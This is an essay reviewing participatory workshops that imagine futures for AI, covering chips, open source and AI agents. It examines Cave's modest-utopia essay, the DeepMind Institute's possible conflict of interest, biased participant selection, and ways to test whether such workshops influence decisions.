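*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a two-day workshop on the computer chips behind AI, held in a European country in early 2025. Participants worked for five hours each day. On the first day, 13 people in three groups discussed the industry's challenges and risks and recommended ways to address them. On the second, 11 people in two groups developed futures, including ideal ones, and looked for measures to reach them. The experts envisioned a sustainable and equitable chip industry.

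The order of the activities makes sense, because people who have just discussed present problems are less likely to design a future that ignores them. But attendance varied with participants' schedules, so at least two people who had helped identify the problems were absent when the others designed the ideal futures.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop on who should be able to see, use and change AI systems. Participants first imagined desirable futures ten years ahead, including the values behind them and the role of AI. They then turned these into action plans across eight dimensions. The organisers chose not to seek consensus, because pressure to agree can silence minorities and hide conflicts of interest. This protects the variety the exercise is meant to produce. But a minister who receives several incompatible plans still has to choose between them,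 and can easily pick the one she already preferred.

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three British workshops about AI agents, held in 2024 and 2025. The first two were for the general public and had eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists and retired people. The third had 43 participants, including government officials, AI experts and people from industry and campaign groups. They worked in five groups with a design workbook. The main results were a varied set of visions and a list of challenges for people who design AI agents. Including officials gives a workshop a better chance of influencing policy, but doesn't show that it did.

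There is no good evidence so far that any of these exercises changed a decision. Köves and colleagues claim only that backcasting can help if decision-makers consider the results. Vicsek and Pinter accept that such exercises remain largely confined to expert workshops and academic settings. The exercises may still have changed participants' thinking, and decisions can take years. But the effect of a workshop's action plan depends on someone outside the workshop carrying it out.

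### Cave's modest utopianism

Cave argues that people need visions of utopia as well as plans to prevent disaster. This addresses a weakness in debates about AI, where a group that discusses only how to avoid losing control of AI research may never ask what the research should be for.

Cave's essay begins with the trouble that utopias cause, then proposes principles for a new, humbler kind and ends with an agenda for building it. He draws on the lesson of the twentieth century that rulers who were certain of their perfect society did terrible things to people who stood in its way. His aim of establishing the *conditions* for human flourishing seems more modest than prescribing how people should flourish, because people with the same freedom and security can still live very differently.

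In the example about AI research, a modest utopia might be a world where people share the benefits widely and can change the research goals when they turn out to be wrong. Its supporters would have to say who loses, what would make them give it up, and how people who don't want it could live, because without such answers the utopia would only sound modest.

The main objection is that the essay appears on a site run by people with a stake in AGI. According to Constantin, the DeepMind Institute's three directors are Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, all senior figures at Google or Google DeepMind, and Legg is also its managing editor. Google benefits if readers take AGI for granted and spend their time on what sort of AGI society they want. In its launch essay, the Institute expects the remaining gaps in today's AI systems to close soon. Vicsek and Pinter warn that positive visions of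 AI could whitewash the agendas of technology companies.

The DeepMind Institute says in its disclaimer that its essays reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. Its founders also expect contributors to disagree. Cave works at Cambridge, and an argument can be right regardless of who publishes it. The launch essay also doesn't read like an advertisement, since it mentions the possible loss of control over systems that improve themselves.

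But the disclaimer deals with what each essay says, and the objection is mostly about which essays the Institute chooses. Even if every contributor is sincere, the editors can leave out people who would reject the whole project. None of the first eight essays has a title that suggests Google should stop trying to build AGI, though this is weak evidence because the Institute is new and titles reveal little. If the Institute publishes a serious argument for stopping, or for a policy that would cost Google a lot of money, the objection will be much weaker. Until then, a group could use Cave's essay as one vision on its map and look elsewhere for the others.

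### Where the exercises go wrong

The choice of participants can decide the result of an exercise. Fifteen of the 16 participants in the Hungarian exercise were men and all were white, although the researchers tried to find a more varied group. They attributed this to who develops AI in Hungary. But an exercise meant to imagine something different from the current industry has a particular reason to recruit people from outside it.

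Critics of the AI industry can also narrow the range of futures people consider. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, announced a participatory workshop and complained that a small elite imagines the future of AI for everyone else. He also dismissed the elite's claims as "AI snake oil" and called AGI a tired trope. If the organisers chose only participants who agreed, nobody there would prepare for futures in which AGI arrives. Organisers could reduce this problem by letting someone who disagrees with them choose a third of the participants, and by publishing who they invited and who refused.

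Groups also tend to reproduce familiar fiction. If a workshop simply asks for visions, participants will probably describe film plots and better household robots, as interviewees in Budapest did. Kherroubi Garcia suggests starting from surprising prompts that seem to have little to do with technology and that anyone can contribute. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has run contests for stories about a plausible and positive world in 2045. Another option is to ask for ordinary details, such as what happens on a Tuesday morning in 2035 and who pays the electricity bill, because participants can't easily take these from a film plot.

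The most common failure may be that the results never reach anyone outside the workshop. Vicsek and Pinter suggest working with schools, policymakers and people who make films and television. This would spread the visions, but organisers could also find a decision for the workshop to inform. Before the workshop, they would name the official who has to decide, the date of the decision and the options in the current draft. Afterwards, they would publish what the official did and why. An official who has agreed to reply in public will find it harder to ignore the report.

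Testing whether the exercises work would require a comparison. Suppose 40 local councils have to decide whether to buy AI tutors, and researchers choose 20 at random to hold a workshop first. The researchers could then count how many councils in each group worked out the cost of an option that wasn't in the first draft, how many changed their decision, and how many regretted their decision three years later. If the two groups had similar results, organisers would need another reason for holding workshops, such as giving people a hearing on something that will affect them.
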